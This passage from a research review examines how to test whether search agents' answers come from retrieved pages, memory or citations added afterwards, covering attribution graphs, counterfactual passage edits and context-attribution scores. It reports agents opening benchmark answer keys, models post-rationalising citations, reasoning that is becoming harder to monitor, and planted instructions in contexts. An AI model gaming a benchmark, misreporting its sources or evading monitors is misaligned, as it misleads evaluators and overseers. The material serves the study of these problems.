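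Average precision for evidence-use edges was about 0.8, so roughly one in five of those the software draws is not in the human graph. If such errors were independent, a path of three evidence-use edges would be entirely correct only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The typical graph for the agent MiroThinker on BrowseComp is 26 edges deep.

The annotators' labels weren't fully independent of the software, because their screen showed the constraint-use edges already filled in, along with the software's candidate parents for each query.

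More importantly, the annotators worked from the same log as the software, with instructions to mark "visible contribution, not possible relevance". If the model already knew Lingle's name and would have searched for it anyway, the annotators and the software would both still draw an edge from the first query to the second. They would agree perfectly even though the passage had no influence, so F1 measures only how well the software reproduces a careful reading of the log.

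### Predicting whether the answer is correct

Sang and colleagues then built graphs for 1,350 runs, in which five agents each answered 270 questions. They calculated three diagnostics for each graph, and these diagnostics depend on the type of question. A question is sequential if the agent must find one thing before it can look for the next, as with Lingle and her party, and parallel if the agent can check the requirements in any order.

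| Diagnostic | Sequential questions | Parallel questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the path to the answer | Share of the evidence-use edges leading to the answer that lie on the longest path | Share of those edges that go straight into the answer |
| Use of the question's requirements | Share of requirements addressed by queries on the longest path | Share addressed by queries that directly support the answer |
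| Reliance on prior knowledge | Whether prior knowledge feeds directly into the answer | Number of directly supporting queries with unsupported content, relative to all directly supporting queries |

In the Lingle graph, both evidence-use edges lie on the longest path, so the first diagnostic is 1. The question has three requirements: the 6th governor of Hawaii, a party, and bills on global warming. The queries cover the first two, but neither includes global warming, so the second diagnostic is 2/3. No edge goes directly from prior knowledge to the answer, so the third is 0.

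Sang and colleagues put the diagnostics on a common scale, then add all of them except the one for prior knowledge, which they subtract. They use AUC to measure how well the total predicts correctness. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one by the same agent, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the five agents, the AUC was between 0.840 and 0.856 on the four sets of questions.

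They also used the total to classify each run as correct or incorrect, and were right 77.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 73.8% of the time when given the full log without the graph, and 67.7% when given only the question, the answer and the list of queries.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the judge. Sang and colleagues chose the cut-off for the graph score using questions with known outcomes, separately for each agent and set of questions, whereas the judge received no such examples. The agents' accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%, so knowing which agent produced a run helps a lot. Going by the accuracies in the paper, guessing each agent's more common outcome on each set of questions would be right about 70% of the time, without reading any logs. The judge also called fewer runs correct. It recognised only 47.5% of the correct runs, against 75.0% for the graph score, but when it called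 a run correct, it was right more often than the graph score was.

There is good evidence that the edges carry some information. On BrowseComp, the number of requirements addressed by any query in the run predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.459. Counting only the requirements addressed by queries on the longest path to the answer raised the AUC to 0.764. Both measures use the same set of requirements and differ only in which queries they count, which the edges determine.

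Still, predicting correctness doesn't show that the individual edges are right. A hard question can make an agent both search in many directions and answer wrongly, so a scattered graph could predict errors even if many of its edges were mistaken. Graphs with different edges can also predict about equally well. When Sang and colleagues rebuilt all 1,350 graphs with two other models, the new graphs matched the originals with an F1 of about 0.87, and their AUCs were still between 0.760 and 0.861.

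Even perfect prediction would leave the question of influence open, since an agent may search only to confirm an answer it already remembers.

### A tidy graph for a wrong answer

Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs in which the graph score and the outcome disagreed. In 68 the score was high but the answer was wrong, and in the other 32 the score was low but the answer was right. In some of those 32 runs, the agent sent many near-identical queries, which spread the support for the answer over several searches.

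In one high-scoring failure, an agent using the small model Qwen3-32B decided without evidence that the clues in a BrowseComp question pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It then kept collecting facts about Mars, even though some of what it retrieved contradicted the question. The run scored well because its queries addressed the question's requirements one after another along a single path to the answer.

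The edges in this graph record that the agent used its results to write later queries. It apparently did, so the edges may all be accurate. But they don't record whether the facts about Mars satisfied the requirements the agent was checking.

The diagnostic for prior knowledge can also miss a guess like this one. The guess would appear as an edge from prior knowledge to the first query that named Mars, but for sequential questions the diagnostic uses only edges into the answer. Once the agent had searched for Mars, the results would contain his name and could appear as the evidence for the answer, even if the agent had first guessed it.

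### A few pages for a person to check

A graph with 103 queries doesn't much help someone who only wants to check an answer. HANSEL, the tool by Zhang and colleagues that restores pages to the state the agent saw, instead gives the user a short list of pages, without showing how each led to the next.

The software first groups consecutive steps at the same web address into one page. GPT-5.4 then receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the grouped steps. It selects the pages someone would need to trace or verify the answer and copies the exact words, filters or search terms that matter on each. Finally, the software repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and typing to restore each page, and highlights the selected parts.

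Across 96 runs, this reduced 497 pages to 227. Human annotators had marked 80.2% of HANSEL's selected pages as evidence, and HANSEL selected 86.3% of all the pages they marked. More worryingly, some of its highlights were wrong because the model had copied a line of reasoning and presented it as text from the page.

HANSEL tells the model that the evidence need not show the answer to be correct, so the user can see the agent's mistakes, such as a search in the wrong city. It also tells the model to leave out abandoned plans and failed searches, which helps a user in a hurry but removes evidence of what influenced the agent. If the Hawaii agent had first considered another governor and dropped him after reading a page, HANSEL would probably omit that page, even though it changed the course of the search. SearchAtlas would keep the search as a node.

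An empty list can also be informative. One agent, asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia, wrote that it was answering from "domain knowledge". HANSEL would list no pages for such an answer, so the user would know to check it independently.

In the user study, the 14 participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They were faster with HANSEL than with source links and reported less effort (2.89 against 4.39 on a seven-point scale). They reached the right answer 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% with source links, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

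Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, though, participants using HANSEL still failed to correct it about a third of the time. Some checked that the agent had taken the expected steps without looking closely at whether those steps were right. A short, well-presented list of evidence may therefore make people more confident in an answer without making them much better at judging it.

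### When an agent opens the answer key

Occasionally a log is strong evidence of influence without a graph. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined runs in which agents found the benchmark's own answers on the web. Software flagged searches and page requests aimed at benchmark sites, and a language model then checked whether the returned text closely matched the question.

In one BrowseComp run, the agent found an entry in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It wrote that the entry might contain the answer directly, and opened it. The entry gave the reference answer, "Chikwe", in several labelled fields. The agent then wrote that the entry "directly gives the answer".

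This is much better evidence than a shared word. The agent stated what it hoped to find before it opened the page, the page contained exactly that, and the agent credited the page afterwards. The answer is also an uncommon name that a model would be unlikely to guess. The agent could still have misreported what influenced it.

If an agent used a page that reveals the benchmark's answer, SearchAtlas would draw an ordinary evidence-use edge from the search to the agent's answer. Its edge types don't distinguish such a page from one about the subject, so a run that used the answer key could look like very efficient research.

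A second run looks similar but supports a weaker conclusion. The agent had to say when the Kenyan author Ken Walibora worked as a probation officer. It suspected that the question came from a benchmark, searched for its exact wording, and found a record with the answer "1988-96". It then answered 1988 to 1996. But it had already found those years in independent sources, so it would probably have given the same answer without the record. Someone who read only the last few steps would miss those sources and overestimate the record's influence.

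Pang and colleagues caution that access to a benchmark answer doesn't by itself show that the answer changed the agent's response. They blocked pages containing the answers and measured accuracy again on the affected questions. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 46.5% for an agent called Agents-A1, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Apodex-mini, so Apodex-mini could usually find the right answer without the leaked pages.

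## Separating retrieved evidence from memory and from citations added afterwards

When an agent retrieves a page that lists Linda Lingle as a Republican and then answers "Republican", SearchAtlas links the search to the answer even if the model had already learned her party in training. To find out whether the page influenced the answer, an investigator has to check how the model answers when the page is missing or contains a different fact.

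### Asking without search

The first test, called a closed-book test, is to give the same model the same question with search turned off. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book scores for six models on four agent benchmarks. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. The average over all models and benchmarks was 38.9%.

One success in four attempts is a lenient standard, because a model that names four different people may include the right one by luck. Asking many times and counting how often the answer appears is more informative. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, asked some of their questions both openly and as multiple choice, and kept only those where the two answers agreed. Questions with few possible answers need extra care, because a model that guesses between the two main American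 parties would get Lingle's right about half the time.

A correct closed-book answer shows that memory could have supplied the answer, but not that it did so in the logged run. In a second experiment in *LiveBrowseComp*, agents searched BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, after the experimenters had removed every document that supported the answer. The agents scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. They often failed to give answers they could produce before searching. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to irrelevant results pulling the models away from correct guesses. Some agents may also have withheld guesses they couldn't confirm, which would be reasonable but would still lower the score.

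If the model gets the closed-book question wrong, a page is more likely to have supplied the fact. This isn't conclusive, because a passage about Lingle's career might help the model recall her party even if it doesn't mention the party. Experimenters can mostly avoid this problem by asking about recent events. LiveBrowseComp introduces a benchmark of 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built, and every model scored under 2% on them without search. Someone investigating a real user's question can't choose the question, so they need another test.

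### Changing the fact in the passage

The second test keeps the passage but replaces the key fact with a false one. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) describes software that finds the answer in a passage and replaces every mention of it with something of the same type, such as one person with another. In the Lingle passage, "Republican" might become "Libertarian". The investigator then compares the new answer with the closed-book answer, a comparison *FIDES* (2026) also uses.

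| Without search | With "Libertarian" in the passage | What the two answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | The model can answer from memory and trusts it over the altered passage. It may or may not have used the original passage. |
| Republican | Libertarian | The model follows the passage over its memory, but could have given its original answer without the passage. |
| Wrong or none | Libertarian | The passage probably supplied the original answer. |
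| Wrong or none | Republican | The fact came from another document, or something in the context helped the model recall it. |
| Any | No answer, or a warning that the evidence conflicts | The change affected the model, but the model didn't accept the new fact. |

A model that still answers "Republican" after the passage is changed to say "Libertarian" may have relied on the passage before the change, then answered from memory only because the altered version looked wrong. If the model could already name Lingle's party from memory but switches to "Libertarian", the passage can influence its answer. Deleting the original passage might still leave the answer unchanged, so a deletion test could miss influence that the alteration test detects.

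The edit can also affect the answer in unintended ways. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) cites evidence that swapping names can by itself spoil a passage's grammar and lower accuracy. Rewriting the whole passage may alter the sentence structure or move the evidence, so *MemoReason* (2026) builds its true and fictitious versions from the same templates. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses two copies of a passage that differ only in one fact, which has a different invented value in each copy. That paper tests a way of storing passages in a model's weights, but the design works equally well for text in the context. If the answer changes to match the invented value in each copy, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

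In early substitution tests, models gave the memorised answer more often than the one in the passage. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that a later study, which used real corrective documents, found that models failed less often to update their answers than earlier work had suggested. The review also cites a finding that the more familiar a model is with a person or thing, the less a passage about it affects the answer. Results from other cases may not carry over, so the test has to use the model and question under investigation.

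With a search agent, changing one passage may not be enough, because the agent can search again and find the true fact elsewhere. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) therefore intercepts every search and returns a document that a language model writes for that query. In one condition, every document is relevant and looks trustworthy but contains severe factual errors. Across 12 systems, agents still answered many HotpotQA questions from memory. Some of these documents may have left the key fact intact, because the instructions asked the model for errors in general, not specifically in that fact. When people checked 50 of the generated documents, their judgements of factual accuracy matched the intended label 85.5% of the time.

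Rousseau and colleagues assume that no current model can answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory. The closed-book scores in LiveBrowseComp contradict this, at least for the larger models tested there.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

These tests are needed even when the agent cites its sources, because a cited document can support a claim without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, December 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving documents and having a model write an answer from them.) A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the claim.

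In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One document in its context states this fact, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answered from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, the same citation is correct but post-rationalised, and the two cases look identical to a reader. A model that only looks for matching words might cite the document about nightlife.

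Under this definition, a faithful citation must also be correct. If the Hawaii agent cited the passage naming Lingle as governor for the claim that she was a Republican, the citation wouldn't be faithful, even though the passage led the agent to her party.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls a citation "faithful" if its source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues would call such a citation "correct". A high faithfulness score may therefore not show where the claim came from.

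Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model trained to write cited answers. The model answered questions using five passages for each. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else.

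These percentages cover only the 63–70% of reruns in which the original phrase reappeared. The abstract's description of up to 57% of citations as lacking faithfulness overstates the result. The experiment measured how often the model cited a planted phrase, which it could do even if it had not answered from memory in the original run.

### Measuring what the planted words do

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with smaller models and added a control. Each model answered from five fixed passages and ended every sentence with one citation. The software picked the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence, appended them to a passage the answer hadn't cited, and ran the model again. It then found the sentence in the new answer most similar to the original one and checked whether it now cited the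 altered passage.

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the software appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

The control uses the same context without the planted words:

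$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{not planted})$$

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and because the model always picks its most likely next word, it reproduces its original answer, which didn't cite the passage.

The control matters much more when the software plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts as following the planted words, the base model follows them 79–90% of the time. But it cites the passage 100% of the time without the planted words, because the software selected a passage that was already cited.

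Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training agents to search makes their citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents trained from it by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. The table shows each model's attributable rate and its difference from the base model in percentage points.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
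|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% (−1.2) | 14.1% (+0.1) | 14.7% (+0.7) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% (+4.3) | 7.5% (−1.6) | 12.2% (+3.1) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% (−0.9) | 13.6% (−1.2) | 18.6% (+3.8) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% (+1.3) | 3.6% (+0.8) | 5.9% (**+3.0**) |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's result on Wikipedia questions as one unfaithful citation in seven. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but across all three Wikipedia sets, 145 of 1,123 claims had unfaithful citations, or about one in eight.

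Only one of the twelve comparisons with the base model was statistically significant, and it was in the wrong direction. R-Search followed the planted words 3.0 points more often than its base model on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). Its rate was also higher on the other three sets, but those differences could be due to chance. No comparison was significant when the software planted the words in a passage from an unrelated question, or when a citation anywhere in the answer counted.

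The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect of training. The agents also couldn't search during the test, because Khan and Bhuyan wanted every model to have the same evidence. The study therefore doesn't show how the agents cite documents they have found themselves.

The rates could also overstate or understate how often models post-rationalise. After the planting, the altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model may cite it because the prompt tells it to answer from the passages. But the test misses a model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the passage that best supports the answer, since four stray words wouldn't mislead it.

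### Many citations aren't even correct

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations in research reports by 14 models were correct. Their software paired each citation with the sentences it appeared to cover and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the factual claims in those sentences. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but pages supported the claims only 39–77% of the time. A faithful citation must be correct, so if the judge was right, no more than that share of citations could be faithful.

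Pages supported the facts less often as two of the models searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, pages supported the facts 78.6% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, the figures were 16.7% and 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources.

Some of the failures may come from the method. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been meant for only some of them. The page may also have changed since the agent read it. Other claims may be unsupported because the agent received only a fragment of the source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, showing the model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400 raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%.

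### Starting from a wrong answer

Evidence and memory are easier to tell apart when the model's memory is wrong. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded wrong closed-book answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions, put each one into the conversation as if the model or the user had just given it, and checked whether the model corrected it. A correct answer is then less likely to come from memory, though a model that was wrong once might have been right on another attempt.

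In the first experiment, four open models couldn't search but received passages containing the right answer. A confident statement of the wrong answer lowered accuracy by two points or less for three of them. Accuracy for the fourth, Nemotron, fell from 73.2% to 57.2%, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on the wrong answer. When the user insisted, the accuracy of gpt-oss also fell by 12.6 points, more often because it declined to answer than because it repeated the error. The passages were the same with and without the wrong answer, so knowing that the right evidence was in the context isn't enough to predict the model's answer.

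Two of the models also ran as search agents on 100 questions. When the conversation contained the wrong answer, Qwen3.5 reached the right answer in 26% of runs and repeated the wrong one in 10%. Nemotron reached the right answer in 19% and repeated the wrong one in 21%. The other runs ended with a different wrong answer or no answer.

To find out where correction fails, Pagadala and colleagues compared four conditions on about 25 questions per agent. The agent searched unaided, with a page containing the answer at the top of its first results, with a decisive passage already in its context, or with a neutral passage already in its context. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over runs with and without the wrong answer in the conversation.

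| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Right page ranked first, against unaided search | +22.0 | +10.0 (could be chance) |
| Decisive passage in context, against unaided search | +57.1 | +26.0 |
| Decisive passage in context, against neutral passage | +51.0 | +22.4 |

Ranking the right page first helped less because the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of those runs. With the decisive passage in context and the wrong answer in the conversation, Qwen3.5 corrected the error on 21 of 25 questions and Nemotron on 9 of 26. Nemotron's main problem was that it often searched until it reached the limit and then returned no answer, which happened in 19 of its 51 completed runs with the decisive passage. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were right.

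The comparison with the neutral passage is good evidence that the decisive passages influenced the answers on average. Pagadala and colleagues caution that the comparison can't establish what evidence the model relied on. In any single run, the agent could still search and might have found the answer on another page.

### The agent's own account of its reasoning

The timing of an agent's reasoning text can by itself be good evidence of where a claim came from. If the agent writes that Lingle was a Republican before any result mentions her party, the claim came from memory, inference or a guess. LiveBrowseComp uses this timing to classify queries. For every model it examined, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

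Relying on the reasons the agent gives is riskier. Khan and Bhuyan cite VERITAS, a 2025 study which found that the reasoning text of Search-R1 and ReSearch doesn't always match their searches, the information they retrieve or their answers. In another study, WikiRecentChanges, models read statements that conflicted with what they had learned. According to *BlindToChange*, when facts had changed, the models often recognised this possibility in their reasoning, but it rarely affected their final answers. An investigator who read only the reasoning would therefore overestimate how much the new statements influenced the answers.

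An agent's final answer can leave out a conflict that its reasoning mentions. Sun and colleagues found that some of the more accurate agents noticed conflicting evidence during a run but gave a wrong answer without mentioning any uncertainty. Deciding whether an agent has noticed a conflict also involves some judgement, since three people labelling the same excerpts agreed only 76% of the time.

Reasoning text may also be getting less informative. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers described a model's written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model's "monitorability", roughly how well an observer can detect what the model is doing, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating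 information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. The tests weren't about search, so they don't show that Astra misreports its sources when it answers an ordinary question. But a model with more control over its reasoning text can more easily use a page without mentioning it, so an investigator shouldn't treat a page's absence from that text as evidence that the model didn't use it.

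## Testing influence with the rest of the context held fixed

An investigator who has the full text of the agent's final context and can run the same model on it can test a document's influence without relying on the agent's own account. The investigator deletes the document, leaves the rest of the context unchanged, and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer. Researchers call this context attribution. It estimates the document's direct effect, meaning its effect with later searches held fixed.

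### Scoring the original answer

The model doesn't write a new answer in this test. The software gives it the question, the remaining documents and the original answer, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer, given the tokens before it. If $Q$ is the question, $S$ the set of documents left in the context and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ the tokens of the answer $R$, then

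$$P(R \mid Q, S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(r_t \mid Q, S, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Write $v(S)$ for this probability. Most papers use its logarithm instead, and some divide the logarithm by the number of tokens.

The result depends on which words of the answer the investigator scores, so to find out where the agent got Lingle's party, the investigator should score only the word "Republican". *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a similar problem in a single agent action, where one part of the history led the agent to choose a tool and another supplied the reservation ID.

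### Three ways to score a document

The simplest score is leave-one-out. For a document $i$ in the full set $D$, it is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

With $n$ documents, this takes $n+1$ runs of the model, one with everything present and one for each deletion.

ContextCite, a method from 2024, deletes random sets of documents many times and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the results. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe it as a form of Lasso regression. Let $x_{ki}$ be 1 if trial $k$ keeps document $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The software then chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

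$$\sum_k \Big(v(S_k) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the document's score. The last term is a penalty that pushes the weights of unimportant documents to zero.

The third score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

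This is the same as adding the documents to an empty context in every order and averaging the change in $v$ when document $i$ goes in. The scores add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, the total change in $v$ from having no documents to having all of them. An exact calculation needs $v$ for every subset, which means 1,024 subsets for ten documents and over a million for twenty.

### When two documents overlap or depend on each other

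Suppose the context has two documents, A and B, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.2 without them and 0.9 with both.

In the first case, either document is enough to raise the probability to 0.9. Deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. The Shapley value averages each document's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. A document adds 0.7 if it goes in first and nothing if it goes in second, so each gets a score of 0.35.

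In the second case, the probability stays at 0.2 unless both documents are present. Deleting either one lowers it by 0.7, so leave-one-out gives each document a score of 0.7. These scores add up to 1.4, twice the 0.7 by which the documents together raised the probability. The Shapley value is again 0.35 for each, because a document contributes nothing if it is added first and 0.7 if it is added second.

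| Score for each document | Either document is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.7 |
| Document alone, compared with none | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The equal Shapley scores hide a difference between the two cases that most investigators want to know about. If document A turns out to be a retracted study, deleting it would make no difference in the first case but would remove the answer in the second. With two documents, the Shapley value is the average of the two rows above it, so it is better to report those rows separately.

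A linear surrogate has the same weakness. When fitted without a penalty to all four combinations of A and B, it gives each document a weight of 0.35 in both cases. However, its errors distinguish the cases. With both documents present, the true probability is 0.9 in each case, but the surrogate predicts 1.075 in the first, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.725 in the second.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried six scoring methods on questions about invented places and people, which a model can't answer from memory. The scores alone were not enough to distinguish duplicates from documents that each supplied half of the answer. The first of two duplicates in the context also got the higher score.

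Part of that difference may come from the wording. In one pair of documents, one described a greeting as "touching elbows" and the other as "the elbow-touch greeting", and the model's answer copied the phrase from whichever came first. The test measures the probability of the answer's exact words, so a document can score well for its phrasing even when another document supplies the same fact.

### Accuracy and cost

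In 2024, the main objection to leave-one-out was how much computation it required. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made it over 300 times faster with three shortcuts. It reuses the model's calculations for the text before each deletion. It scores whole paragraphs first, then scores individual sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model still had a correlation of 0.88.

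With all of these shortcuts, scoring the documents took about a thirtieth of the time the model needed to write the answer. But Liu and colleagues mainly measured how well the shortcuts reproduced true leave-one-out scores. Even if they matched exactly, two duplicate documents would still score 0 each, because removing one leaves the other in the context.

Nematov and colleagues measured how much this matters for retrieved documents. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with ten documents, five of them relevant. They tried every combination to find the two, three, four or five documents whose joint removal most lowered the answer's probability, then checked how many of these each method ranked at the top. Across three small models, leave-one-out found 52–62% of them and exact Shapley values found 70–80%. When the task was to pick five of the ten documents, leave-one-out found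 59–61%, little better than the half expected from guessing. ContextCite found 73–82% using 100 random subsets, so it did as well as exact Shapley values with about a tenth of the computation.

Agents often have far more than ten documents in their context. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested contexts thousands of words long, in which they had planted text that made the model answer wrongly. Their method, TracLLM, searches for the five texts that contributed most to the answer. It divides the context into at most ten groups, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits those in half and repeats until each group is a single text. The table gives the share of each method's top five texts that were planted, and the computing time per answer. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, here with documents averaging about 11,000 words.

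| Method | Planted instructions, MuSiQue | Time | Planted false documents, Natural Questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |
| Each text alone | 94% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| Shapley, from a few sampled orders | 68% | 456 s | 82% | 152 s |
| ContextCite | 72% | 411 s | 83% | 180 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |

Leave-one-out did badly because the researchers had planted up to five texts that could each produce the wrong answer alone, like the two documents in the first worked case. This also explains why showing the model one text at a time did so well with so little computation. When the wrong answer depended on two planted instructions together, that method found only 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%.

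TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of the increases for each group, and it combines three kinds of score by taking the highest. Its scores are therefore useful for ranking texts, but unlike Shapley values, they don't add up to the total effect. Planted instructions are also easier to identify than ordinary evidence, because they are meant to override everything else in the context.

Random deletions waste many runs on documents that clearly don't matter. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) choose each deletion based on the results of earlier ones. They also use a linear surrogate, but track how uncertain each weight is. In each round, the software draws a plausible set of weights, keeps only the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, measures the answer's probability given those sentences, and updates its estimates.

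With 40 runs of the model per question, this method's top-ranked sentence was one that people had marked as a supporting fact in 78% of 200 HotpotQA questions. The figure was 68% for SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, and 5.5% for a random ranking. This measures agreement about support, so a sentence that people marked but that didn't affect the answer would count as a hit. Pan and colleagues also report a direct test of influence, in which deleting the method's top three sentences reduced the answer's probability more than deleting the top three from SHAP or ContextCite. The advantage shrinks with more runs, and they expect the older methods to catch up or do better when compute isn't limited.

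### When the provider withholds probabilities

As first defined, all of these scores require the probability of each token in the original answer. Pan and colleagues note that many commercial services return token probabilities but some don't. Even those that do may return them only for text the model has just written, while this test needs them for an answer the investigator supplies.

One alternative is to let the model write a new answer after each deletion and measure how many words and phrases the new answer shares with the original. Wang, Zou and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini and still found 90% of the planted texts. Deleting the five top-ranked texts cut the rate at which the model gave the attacker's intended wrong answer from 75% to zero. But word overlap also falls when the model rephrases its answer, so a deleted text can seem influential even when the facts in the answer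 haven't changed.

For a short answer like "Republican", the investigator can count how often it appears over many repeats, as in a closed-book test. This works well only for large effects, because small ones take too many repeats to detect. If the answer's frequency drops from 0.9 to 0.85 without the passage, the investigator needs roughly 350 answers with the passage and 350 without it to distinguish the drop from chance.

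Another option is to score the closed model's answer with an open model. AttriBoT reports high correlations between models of the same family, but there is less reason to expect them between different families. For example, if the closed model had learned Lingle's party in training and the open one hadn't, the open model's scores would suggest that the passage supplied a fact the closed model already had.

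Software that compares texts doesn't need probabilities. *LMLineage* (2026) presents a system that runs beside an agent and matches each sentence the agent writes to web pages, prompts and stored memories. The matches show which sources support a sentence, but not whether those sources influenced it.

### What the frozen context leaves out

In the Hawaii run, the final context contains both the passage naming Lingle and the later one giving her party. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of "Republican" is 0.2 with neither passage, 0.2 with only the first, 0.85 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. The second passage alone raises the probability almost as much as both together because it is the only one that mentions a party. The leave-one-out scores are 0.05 for the first passage and 0.7 for the second, and the Shapley values are 0.025 and 0.675.

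The first passage scores near zero, although the agent needed the name it gave to find the second. The score correctly estimates the first passage's direct effect, because the test deletes that passage but keeps everything it led to.

Nematov and colleagues found the same pattern with questions that needed two documents. One question was about the salary of the most popular actor on an invented planet. One document named the actor and another gave her salary. All six methods gave more credit to the document with the salary, even when the researchers swapped the order. The researchers had intended the documents to be useful only together, but a model may well answer with the only salary in its context, even without the document that names the actor.

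The agent's own writing causes a second problem. If the agent noted "Lingle was a Republican" just before answering, that note stays in the context when the investigator deletes the passage about her party, so the passage may also score near zero. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's customer service agent tells a user that travel insurance will give a full refund. Scoring the whole conversation together ranks the message confirming the cancellation highest, though it contains nothing about insurance. The claim rests on the user's illness and an insurance record the agent had looked up much earlier, and the agent had already combined the two in one of its own messages.

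The remedy is to work backwards from the claim. The software scores everything before the claim and keeps up to three of the highest-scoring messages. For each message the agent wrote, it repeats the process with that message as the text to explain. For each tool result, it tries to explain the request that produced it. It stops when it reaches something from the user or the system prompt.

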